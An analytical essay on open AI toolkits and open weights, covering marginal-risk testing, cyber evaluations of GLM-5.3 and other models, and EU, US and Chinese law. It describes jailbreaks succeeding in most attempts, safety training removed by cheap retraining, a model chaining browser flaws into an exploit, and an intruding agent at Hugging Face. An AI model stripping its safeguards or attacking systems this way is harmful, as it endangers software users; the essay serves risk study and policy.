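People were debating openness in AI before trained models were worth much to outsiders. Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* treated openness mainly as publishing source code, software platforms and research ideas. It also discussed openness about data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, but did not list trained models as a separate category.

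Bostrom expected more openness to be beneficial in the short term because more people could use the latest methods, though the extra benefit would be small since so much was already public. His main concern was a later race to build superintelligent AI. If all developers had the same algorithms and code, they would differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them would be close to the lead. In a close race, a leader that took six months to make its system safe, or used a safety method that made the system a hundred times slower, could lose its lead to a less careful rival. But a close race would also make it harder for a small group to monopolize the benefits.

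This argument applies more strongly to toolkits and training recipes than to weights. A published recipe lets competitors use the leader's methods. Competitors can also fine-tune or distill from weights that are several months old, but those weights do not bring them level with the leader. If Anthropic published the methods that make its training unusually efficient, that would probably tighten the race more than Moonshot's release of K3 did. Weights matter more for misuse, because a scammer can do much more with K3's weights than with Anthropic's recipe.

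OpenAI's founders also promised openness without clearly distinguishing between releasing tools and releasing trained models. Co-founder Elon Musk said in 2015 that the best defense against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Releasing a framework, a research paper or a trained model would each satisfy that promise in some sense, but would give people very different abilities. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that even AI safety researchers disagreed about how open the field should be, and that many people feared leaving a few with the power to create advanced AI and determine its values.

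OpenAI released the code and weights of its first language model, GPT-1, but held back GPT-2 for nine months, partly because people might use it to produce spam, according to RedMonk. Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's founders, later predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) also gives a less flattering explanation, that OpenAI became more secretive just as its models became commercially valuable. The two motives are compatible, and it is unclear from the timing which mattered more.

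### Releases that straddle the line

Some toolkits give users a trained model even though they do not contain one. With Hugging Face's Transformers library, for example, two lines of code are enough:

```
from transformers import pipeline
chat = pipeline("text-generation", model="Qwen/Qwen3-8B")
```

The first time this program runs, the library downloads Qwen's weights. For some tasks, it uses a default model if the user does not name one. Anyone reviewing the library's safety has to consider what it downloads as well as its code.

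Datasets can also behave like software. The intruder at Hugging Face got in through a malicious dataset that made the company's processing system run code. Someone who checked only the text in such a dataset could miss the danger.

Distillation software has many ordinary uses. RedMonk lists several models that developers distilled from larger models of their own, including Google's Gemma and Anthropic's Haiku. The letter defends the technique, and Amodei objects to industrial-scale distillation of other companies' models. The same code can distill a developer's own model or another company's, so a rule about the software would not address the dispute, which is about whose model supplies the answers. Reinforcement-learning software is similar, because how much it adds depends on the starting model and the training tasks.

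Agent software is the hardest case because it contains no weights but lets a model act. Hugging Face found that the intruding agent seemed to be using software made for security research, and that it carried out many thousands of actions across numerous temporary computing environments. A model that can only answer questions could not have done this. The dri.es post makes the more general point that the people who build an agent can prevent or permit harm through their decisions about what it can access and when it needs a person's approval.

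### The case for scrutinizing toolkits too

The best argument for reviewing toolkits starts with the fact that, like weights, they can't be recalled once released. People who use one to train a model from scratch also don't have to remove any safeguards, because the model has none until they add them. Training is getting cheaper too, and if the trend in the cost comparison continues, a model like Kimi K2 will cost around $170,000 to pretrain in two years. Public toolkits and recipes help spread those savings.

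Defenders of open toolkits reply that developers use the same framework to train translation systems, medical models and everything else, so withholding it would hurt far more harmless projects than dangerous ones. Chips and data still limit what people can build with it. Amodei's proposal for chip controls also assumes this, since restricting chips would achieve little if software were the scarce resource. Bostrom noted that releasing more software adds little when so much is already public.

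This reply is convincing for PyTorch. Its maintainers can protect the installation process and respond quickly to attacks like the one in 2022, but they could not usefully predict every model someone might train.

The reply is weaker for software that reduces the need for chips and data. Distillation reduces it by training a model on a stronger model's answers, so Amodei thinks it partly defeats chip controls. Agent software can require even less computing power and data, because the user may only have to connect it to an existing free model.

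The case for releasing software also depends on how general the software is. Bostrom broadly favored openness in the short term but made an exception for code with a dangerous purpose, such as code for autonomous weapons. A program designed to break into computer networks deserves the same caution, even if it contains no trained model. Its developer could test it with the best open-weight models available, since an attacker would probably use those.

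## Testing how much risk a release adds

Testing the risk of a release requires comparing it with what people could already do without it. A language model that explains how a virus spreads adds little danger if Wikipedia explains it too. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls the additional harm a release makes possible its "marginal risk".

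### The six steps

Their method, which they adapted from computer security, goes as follows:

1. Name the threat. Say who the attackers are, what resources they have and what they would do. "Cybersecurity" is too broad, because finding flaws in software and writing malware need separate answers.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses, such as spam filters, laws and police work.
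4. Look for evidence of added risk. The release may let attackers do something new, or do something old in a way that existing defenses can't handle.
5. Ask how hard the new risk is to defend against. Defenders will adapt, sometimes with the help of the same model.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

An example shows why the fifth step matters. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 break-ins a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million, for a total of $20 million. A new model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 percent, so the damage rises to $45 million and the marginal risk is $25 million a year. If defenders then use the same model to fix flaws and bring the success rate down to 1.5 percent, the damage is $22.5 million and the marginal risk is $2.5 million. Most model tests try to measure how much better attackers would get, which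 is only one part of this calculation.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two threats. They judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had free tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They found considerable added risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop could already produce such images, but people can tune an open image generator to depict a particular person and then share it with unskilled users. The generators run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can monitor their use.

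The paper also checks seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and finds six of them incomplete. None of those six could show on its own that open models had increased the danger, though their findings may still be correct. The paper's many authors include employees of Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, which publish or host open models.

The finding about software flaws is out of date. It relied on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, and in early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had used an open model this way. The method still works, but researchers have to repeat the assessment as models improve.

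### A training library and a near-frontier model

The table compares two releases that might help a criminal group with few expert hackers break into companies through software flaws. One is a new distributed-training library, which splits the training of a model across many chips. The other is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026.

| Step | New training library | GLM-5.3 |
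|---|---|---|
| Threat | The group trains its own model to attack software | The group downloads a model that can already do it |
| Existing risk | PyTorch already splits training across chips | Expert hackers, free attack tools and older open models |
| Existing defenses | The cost of chips, data and staff | Layered security, software updates and rewards for reporting flaws |
| Evidence of added risk | How much less the group would have to spend on training | How many more working attacks it could build |
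| Ease of defense | Limits on chips would still work | Updates help, but many owners install them slowly |
| Main uncertainty | How fast training gets cheaper | Whether a lack of skill is what holds attackers back |

The library contains no model, so its developer can't test it by asking questions about viruses or software flaws. The developer can instead compare the cost of a training run with and without the library. If the library made training 20 percent cheaper, a run like Kimi K2's would cost about $4.9 million in chip time instead of $6.1 million. Almost no criminal group could afford $4.9 million but not $6.1 million, and a government that wanted such a model could afford either. The added risk is therefore small, but it would not be if the library cut the cost to a few thousand dollars.

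For GLM-5.3, the group can skip training altogether, so the answer depends on how well the model attacks real software. That takes experiments.

### Does each release raise the baseline for the next?

Releases that each add little risk can add a lot together. If some kind of fraud costs $100 million a year and each new open model raises the current total by 5 percent, the annual cost reaches $163 million after ten releases, though every developer can truthfully say that its own release made little difference. A model that would have looked alarming if released first can look harmless if released tenth, because its risk is measured against what the other nine already made possible.

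One reply is that defenses improve between releases, so adding up the increases in risk from each release overstates the total. If software companies fix the flaws that one model can find, for example, the next model of the same ability does less harm. This reply is reasonable for software but much less so for biology.

Another argument for releasing a model is that holding it back changes little if a competitor will soon publish something similar. This may be true, but every developer can say the same about its competitors. The first company to reach a new level of ability also can't rely on this argument, because it has no earlier release to point to.

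The best reply is to change the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow baselines other than the present, including hypothetical ones, so a tester could compare each model with what was available on a fixed date. A developer can also set an absolute limit that applies regardless of what else is on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues' method doesn't set that limit, and they say the method is not a complete way to decide on a release, since it leaves out the benefits and any threat nobody has thought of.

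### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI assessed their risk using both an absolute limit and a marginal comparison. For the absolute limit, the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, a danger level set in OpenAI's own safety rules. For the marginal comparison, it examines whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

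In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker could do with an open-weight model by fine-tuning it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, the two areas they considered most worrying. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a threat and trained the model on them using reinforcement learning, with access to web browsing. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

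Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High level. On most of the biology tests, some other open model scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology but did not substantially advance it. These results contributed to the decision to release the model.

This is a much better test than asking the finished model harmful questions and counting its refusals. OpenAI had better training tools than almost any attacker, so its result was probably close to the worst that anyone could have done with the model that summer. But the weights are still available, and training methods and agent software have improved since then, so an attacker today might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI could in 2025. OpenAI also set the danger threshold, ran the tests and had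 its own advisory group judge the result.

Few other developers have reported anything similar. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had published tests of malicious fine-tuning before release.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Government institutes can test open models without waiting for the developer. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how long it takes open models to match the hacking ability of closed ones. The delay gives defenders who can use the best closed models some time to prepare.

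AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen need only a general technical background, and eight would normally need an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task.

The second kind is a simulated attack on a whole network. The main example, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Each model had ten runs, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

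| Test | Open model | Closed model for comparison | Gap in release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Equal to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Equal to Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

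AISI's headline figure of four to seven months comes from the first three rows. For most of 2025, its internal tests showed a gap of six to ten months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) separately found that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had similar cyber ability, which supports the four-month figure.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although repeated attempts don't help with a step that the model can't do.

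The estimate has several weaknesses, most of which AISI points out. It covers only two open models. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of them, so the real gap may be a little smaller. Its simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders, which made them easier to attack than a well-defended company's. AISI also warned that its result could not be used to predict how soon open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026. Those models had shown some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had recorded.

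### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because it could build sophisticated attacks by itself. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained GLM-5.3, through practice, to find software flaws. Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks to finish its security checks. Gabriel Wagner, an AI governance researcher at the safety consultancy Concordia AI, told the reporters Baptista and Chen that this seemed to be the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying weights.

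On September 29 Anthropic published its own tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the model was strong at building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives the main figures:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Build a complete exploit for a known flaw in V8, part of the Chrome browser | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
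| Take control of a program from an open-source project | 4 of 100 tasks | 6 of 100 tasks |

An Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 spend a day looking for flaws in a popular browser and supervised it for less than an hour. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

On the first test, the difference between 12 and 14 percent is too small to show that either model is better. The second test is less conclusive. The older GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 solved none of its 100 tasks, and Anthropic treats the rise from zero to four as crossing a threshold. But if two equally good models each had one try and solved four different tasks between them, the newer one would solve all four one time in 16. The browser experiment is more convincing because it used new flaws in real software.

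Anthropic sells closed models and has argued for mandatory testing, so it matters that others reached similar conclusions. Fasano and colleagues cite a September assessment in which CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, though it trailed the leading closed ones (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

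Not every large open model has this ability. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, US and UK testers found in July that Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on any of the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, the collection that includes the V8 test. Size is therefore a poor predictor of this risk, and what a developer trains a model to do seems to matter more.

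Actual harm is the hardest thing to measure. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. A month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, there was little public evidence of damage. A wave of serious flaws in widely used software followed, and some people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by the earlier view but is "nervous about it" and no longer thinks "fine" is the right word.

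A quiet September is weak evidence of safety, because attackers need time to turn a flaw into a profitable crime, and victims may not notice. The October disclosures are weak evidence of harm, because defenders found many of the flaws by looking for them, and no one can tell from a published flaw alone which model found it. Lambert also describes a test in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from Firefox users. The exploit is only one of several steps in such a crime, since a criminal would still have to get people to visit the site.

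Together, the tests show that GLM-5.3 gives unskilled attackers abilities that no earlier open model gave them. The amount of damage depends mostly on how quickly companies fix their software.

### Why refusals give little protection

Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models. Training GLM-5.3 to refuse more often would stop some casual misuse, but it would not stop anyone prepared to retrain the model.

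A language model learns most of what it knows during pretraining. Developers add refusals later, with a much smaller amount of training that mainly changes which requests the model answers. The knowledge is still in the weights, and a little more training can undo the refusals. Researchers found a single pattern behind refusals in 13 open models, which shows how shallow the effect of this later training can be.

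Removing a model's safeguards is cheap. Vonk puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3. Casper and colleagues note that people have already published thousands of language models with their safeguards deliberately removed. The developer of a closed model can also watch for suspicious requests and ban accounts, which isn't possible when people run a model's weights on their own computers.

High refusal rates in a model's documentation are therefore a poor measure of the risk of releasing its weights. The results of a test like OpenAI's, in which the testers tried to retrain the model, are more useful to a recipient.

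### Safeguards that might survive retraining

The most promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the pretraining data. Developers use a classifier to find and remove it, for example papers on how to make viruses more dangerous. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has substantially reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, and that some filtered models resisted thousands of steps of later training meant to restore it.

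One such filter used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model. If the same share held for a training run like Kimi K2's, filtering would cost less than $61,000. It is harder to estimate how much knowledge the model loses, because the filter also removed many harmless documents. A developer who discovers a mistake in the filter after pretraining may have to repeat the pretraining.

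Filtering works best when the danger comes from knowledge of a whole scientific field. It did not make toxic behavior or weak refusals harder to bring back, and it failed in some tests on narrower scientific topics. An attempt to use it on gpt-oss was also ineffective. Hacking is especially difficult to filter because the same knowledge helps people attack and repair software. A company that wants its model to program very well has little reason to remove that knowledge, and Z.ai added practice instead.

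A filtered model can also look up information. In one experiment, a model that knew almost nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a document containing the answers. A person without training might struggle to find and use the right document. A model might too, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

Later in the process, developers can train a model to resist alteration. In one version, the training software repeatedly makes changes like those an attacker would make, then adjusts the weights so that such changes achieve less. Developers often report that these methods withstand thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers tried to break them, the best lasted only a few hundred training steps, and some of the more durable ones made the model noticeably worse at ordinary tasks. The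 methods also tend to protect against only the kinds of change that the developer simulated.

Even a tenfold improvement might not be enough because, as Casper and colleagues point out, thousands of training steps can take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker also needs suitable training examples, but it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is.

A third idea is to build models from separable modules. The developer would train the model so that dangerous knowledge collected in one part, then delete that part before publishing the rest. Approved laboratories could use the complete version. The developer would then not have to choose between a filtered model and a full one before an expensive training run. To show that this works, the developer would have to prove that the published part had not learned the same things and could not relearn them with little further training. Deleting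 a few of the many blocks in an existing mixture-of-experts model would not remove the dangerous knowledge, because ordinary training doesn't sort the blocks neatly by subject.

Casper and colleagues don't include separable modules in their list of 16 open problems. The nearest approach they discuss is split deployment, in which users run most of the model and the developer keeps some layers on its server. Split deployment is slow because the two computers have to communicate for every token. If the hidden part is small, attackers may be able to reconstruct it. Users also can't run the model without the developer, so this is no longer an open-weight release.

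Developers disclose little about any of these methods. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025:

| Safeguard | Families whose documents mention it |
|---|---|
| Removing unsafe training data | 6 of 10 |
| Training that resists alteration | 0 of 10 |
| Tests of malicious retraining | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Staged release by technical means | 0 of 10 |
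| Ways to trace copies of the model | 0 of 10 |

Some developers may have used methods they did not mention. The six passages in the first row range from a few sentences to a full section, and some describe later safety training rather than filtering before pretraining.

For now, filtering is worth using against biological threats, and the other two approaches need more evidence before anyone relies on them. None of the three would have made GLM-5.3 safe to release while keeping it as good at finding flaws.

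### Safety research that needs weights

Open weights also reduce some risks, because outsiders can find problems that a developer missed or preferred not to publish. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on computers that did not belong to Z.ai, so Z.ai could not refuse the tests, watch them or quietly change the model while they were running. Anthropic could examine a competitor's product in the same way. AISI says some of its research on the inner workings of models requires the weights.

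Kapoor and colleagues give two more reasons why researchers need open models. Companies retire closed models, and then nobody can repeat experiments on them. A closed model's safety features can also block legitimate work, such as a study that simulated how people behave online, including how they insult each other.

Some audits require the training data as well as the weights, such as testing whether a model exaggerates the biases in that data. Casper and colleagues add that some developers of open models still use legal terms or technical obstacles that discourage outsiders from testing safeguards in good faith.

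Open models also have a benefit that no safety test can measure. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, one of Casper's co-authors, says in Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) that the clearest argument for open models is that they stop a few companies from gaining too much power.

It makes sense to judge the research benefits of a release by the same marginal standard as its risks. Researchers made the discovery about refusals on models well behind the best of their time, and similar work can continue on existing open models. A new release adds most to research when the model behaves in ways older models do not. GLM-5.3 meets that condition for people who study AI hacking, but Z.ai could have given many of them access without publishing the weights.

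## How the law treats toolkits and models

OpenAI chose to test gpt-oss before publishing it, and Z.ai chose to delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights. Whether the law requires such steps depends on what a developer publishes and where. In the European Union, the United States and China, someone who publishes a toolkit has almost no AI-specific legal duties. The rules for publishing weights vary more, and several changed in 2026.

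### Toolkits in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It has strict rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A company that sells such a system must document how it works and may need help from the suppliers of its parts. Article 25(4) therefore requires these suppliers to agree in writing to provide the necessary information and technical access. Hartnett (2024) explains in *State of Open* that people who publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source license are exempt from this duty, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

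If a company trains its hiring software with PyTorch, for example, PyTorch's maintainers don't have to sign anything, and the company has to rely on the public documentation. The seller of a proprietary training library would have to sign. *Recital 89*, part of the Act's explanatory text, encourages open-source developers to publish model cards and data sheets but does not require them to. An openly licensed dataset would probably count as a component too, although this is not explicit in the Act.

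A second exemption covers finished AI systems. The Act "does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licenses", as Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) quotes it, unless they are high-risk, prohibited or covered by Article 50, which applies to systems that interact directly with people, among others. The exemption rarely matters for a framework, because a framework contains no model. An open-source chatbot isn't fully exempt, because it interacts with people, and its developer still has to make sure that users know they are talking to a machine.

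In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that would mainly delay the rules for high-risk systems. Suppliers of parts for such systems should check the dates in the current version of the Act.

### Weights in the AI Act

The exemption for components does not cover general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use 10²³ FLOP of training compute as a rough minimum for a model that generates text, images or video. The larger Comma model is just below this, at 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, while the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 is well above it, at about 7 × 10²³.

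Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2, 2025, with exemptions for some research models as well as open-source ones, according to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025). Article 53(2) removes two of the four basic duties for open-source models, unless the model has what the Act calls systemic risk:

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
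|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The training summary may be the hardest of these for many open developers, since Islam and Zaman found that few adequately explain how they acquired their data.

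To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. The license must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The accounting firm BDO explains in *Navigating the AI Act* that a license does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or limits the number of users. The developer can't charge for access to the model but can sell optional services alongside it.

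Olmo 3.1's Apache 2.0 license should meet these conditions. Kimi K3's license probably doesn't, because some hosting companies need a signed agreement before they can use the model commercially. Unlike the Open Source AI Definition, the Act does not require developers to release training code, so a developer that publishes only weights and basic documentation under a permissive license can qualify for the exemption without meeting the definition.

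Builders who fine-tune someone else's model rarely take on these duties. Under the guidelines, they normally become the provider of a new general-purpose model only if they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. The African-language project used about 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP to adapt Llama 3.1, less than 0.1 percent of the original training compute.

### The threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP

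A model has systemic risk under the Act if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to meet this test if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $20 million of chip time at the $2.95 price in the cost comparison. The FLOP total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

Kimi K3 is probably close to the threshold. If Moonshot used as many tokens as it did for K2, pretraining took

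6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is 3 percent below the threshold, so a modest amount of reinforcement learning would put the model above it. Moonshot would then lose any exemption it had, whatever license it used.

A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission, but it can argue that the model does not present systemic risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risks. It may need to do so more often as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold each year, a developer could match today's 10²⁵ FLOP model next year with about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Compute is also a poor guide to some dangers, such as GLM-5.3's skill at hacking.

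### Published software and weights in US export law

The Export Administration Regulations, the main US restriction on sending technology abroad, do not apply to unclassified technology or software that someone has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). Posting a file on a public website meets this condition. The regulations still apply to some published encryption software and to published files that a machine can use directly to make a gun.

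This exclusion covers both PyTorch and the weights of an open model. It might not cover weights that are only partly public, so if a developer approves each download individually or forbids recipients to share the file, the weights may still need an export license.

In January 2025, near the end of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a license requirement, coded 4E091, for exporting the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. An exception allowed exports to companies based in 18 friendly countries if they met security conditions. For most other destinations, the Bureau planned to refuse license applications by default.

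The Bureau said it was controlling weights rather than code because a model's design and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, while training new weights takes thousands of chips. Someone who obtained only the code would still lack a working model.

It left out published weights because it knew of no open-weight model above 10²⁶ FLOP, judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones, and decided that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now". As an example of those benefits, it mentioned small companies that had built leading translation products on open models. The telecommunications agency NTIA had reached a similar conclusion in July 2024. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor them and be ready to act.

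Closed models less capable than the best open model were also exempt from the license requirement, since an attacker could download the open model instead. This was a marginal-risk test, and its baseline would have risen with each stronger open release. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that the exemptions made the rule largely symbolic. A company would have needed permission to send weights to one partner in India, but not to publish the same weights for everyone. The rule could still have reduced theft of closed models, which was one of its purposes.

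Companies never had to comply with the rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and the law firm Pillsbury reports that Congress's auditors considered the decision not to enforce it to be itself a rule, subject to the law on congressional review. In November 2026 the Bureau formally repealed most of the original rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that 4E091 was removed on November 19.

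The new rule also requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if the exporter knows that the center will provide a significant amount of computing, equivalent to roughly 750 H100s, to companies based in China. At the speed assumed in the cost comparison, 750 chips could pretrain a model like Kimi K2 in just under four months, so the rule still allows serious training runs without a license, but not the largest ones.

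### The order to restrict Anthropic's hosted models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order covered Anthropic's foreign-national employees. Lawfare reports that the government was concerned about a possible way around the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and describes the order as the first US export control on an AI model rather than on chips. The 2025 rule had also applied to model weights, but it was not enforced.

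Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone. The Commerce Department ended the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the order was lawful. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But a Fable user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights, design or source code. The Bureau had previously treated cloud computing as a service that the rules do not cover, and the 2025 rule added no restrictions on API access.

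The government could answer that customers can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation. The essay compares this to software that a company distributes only in machine-readable form. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, yet the rules do not treat giving the machine-readable version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is good, though distilling a model may be much easier than reconstructing a large program.

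The order would not have worked on published weights. Export rules no longer apply to weights once a developer has published them, even though handing over a model's weights is much more clearly a transfer of technology than using them to answer questions. Anthropic could obey by switching off its own service, but if Meta had received such an order about Llama, it could have removed the files only from its own pages, and copies on other people's computers would have remained.

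The government would have to act before publication, while the weights are still subject to the rules. That could raise a constitutional problem, because requiring a license to publish may restrict speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

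The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT license. Lawfare calls the release the market's reply, though Z.ai must have prepared the model long before. The timing still shows how easily foreign customers could find an alternative, though not quite an equal one. Cody argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) that such alternatives made the order hard to sustain. Anthropic also agreed to more safeguards in return for the government ending the order.

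### What happened to the proposals against Chinese models

In July 2026 some US officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation of American models. Export controls govern what leaves the United States, so they are poorly suited to keeping Chinese weights out. Rules on imported technology would fit better, but they would restrict American users more directly.

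Technology companies campaigned against the idea, including through the July letter. By August the administration had a voluntary safety review for advanced models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) reports that the review apparently left out all open models, American and Chinese. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, credits the exclusion partly to the companies' campaign. He also calls the review voluntary in name only, because companies that refuse could face export controls.

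On November 4, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether the government could implement one.

### State laws and bills in Congress

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and put most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Neither law exempts open-weight models or applies to toolkits.

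The laws probably affect few open releases for now. The estimate above puts K3 at about a tenth of the compute threshold. According to Kaplan, even most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 are below it.

California's law also contains a kind of marginal-risk test. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in a similar form on Wikipedia or in another source that isn't a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). A developer can't use this exclusion by showing that an earlier open-weight model already provides the information, so one release doesn't raise the baseline for the next.

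Congress has passed nothing comparable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals to regulate frontier models, each of which would let the government block a dangerous one. Their effect on open releases would depend heavily on timing:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. This could work for open weights, because the government would decide while the developer still had the only copy.
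- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. This could be especially risky for open developers, who can't supervise or update other people's copies.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Its power to block a model would do little about weights that were already public.

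### China

China's leader, Xi Jinping, said in July 2026 that countries should encourage open source and openness. Some observers took this as a firm commitment to open weights, but Webster (2026) disagrees in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* because the same speech called for AI to be secure and controllable. The phrase about openness also goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before companies had built any large language models.

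China's 2023 regulation on generative AI applies to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that hosts Kimi K3 for the public there has to comply. Publishing model weights or a framework does not by itself seem to count as such a service.

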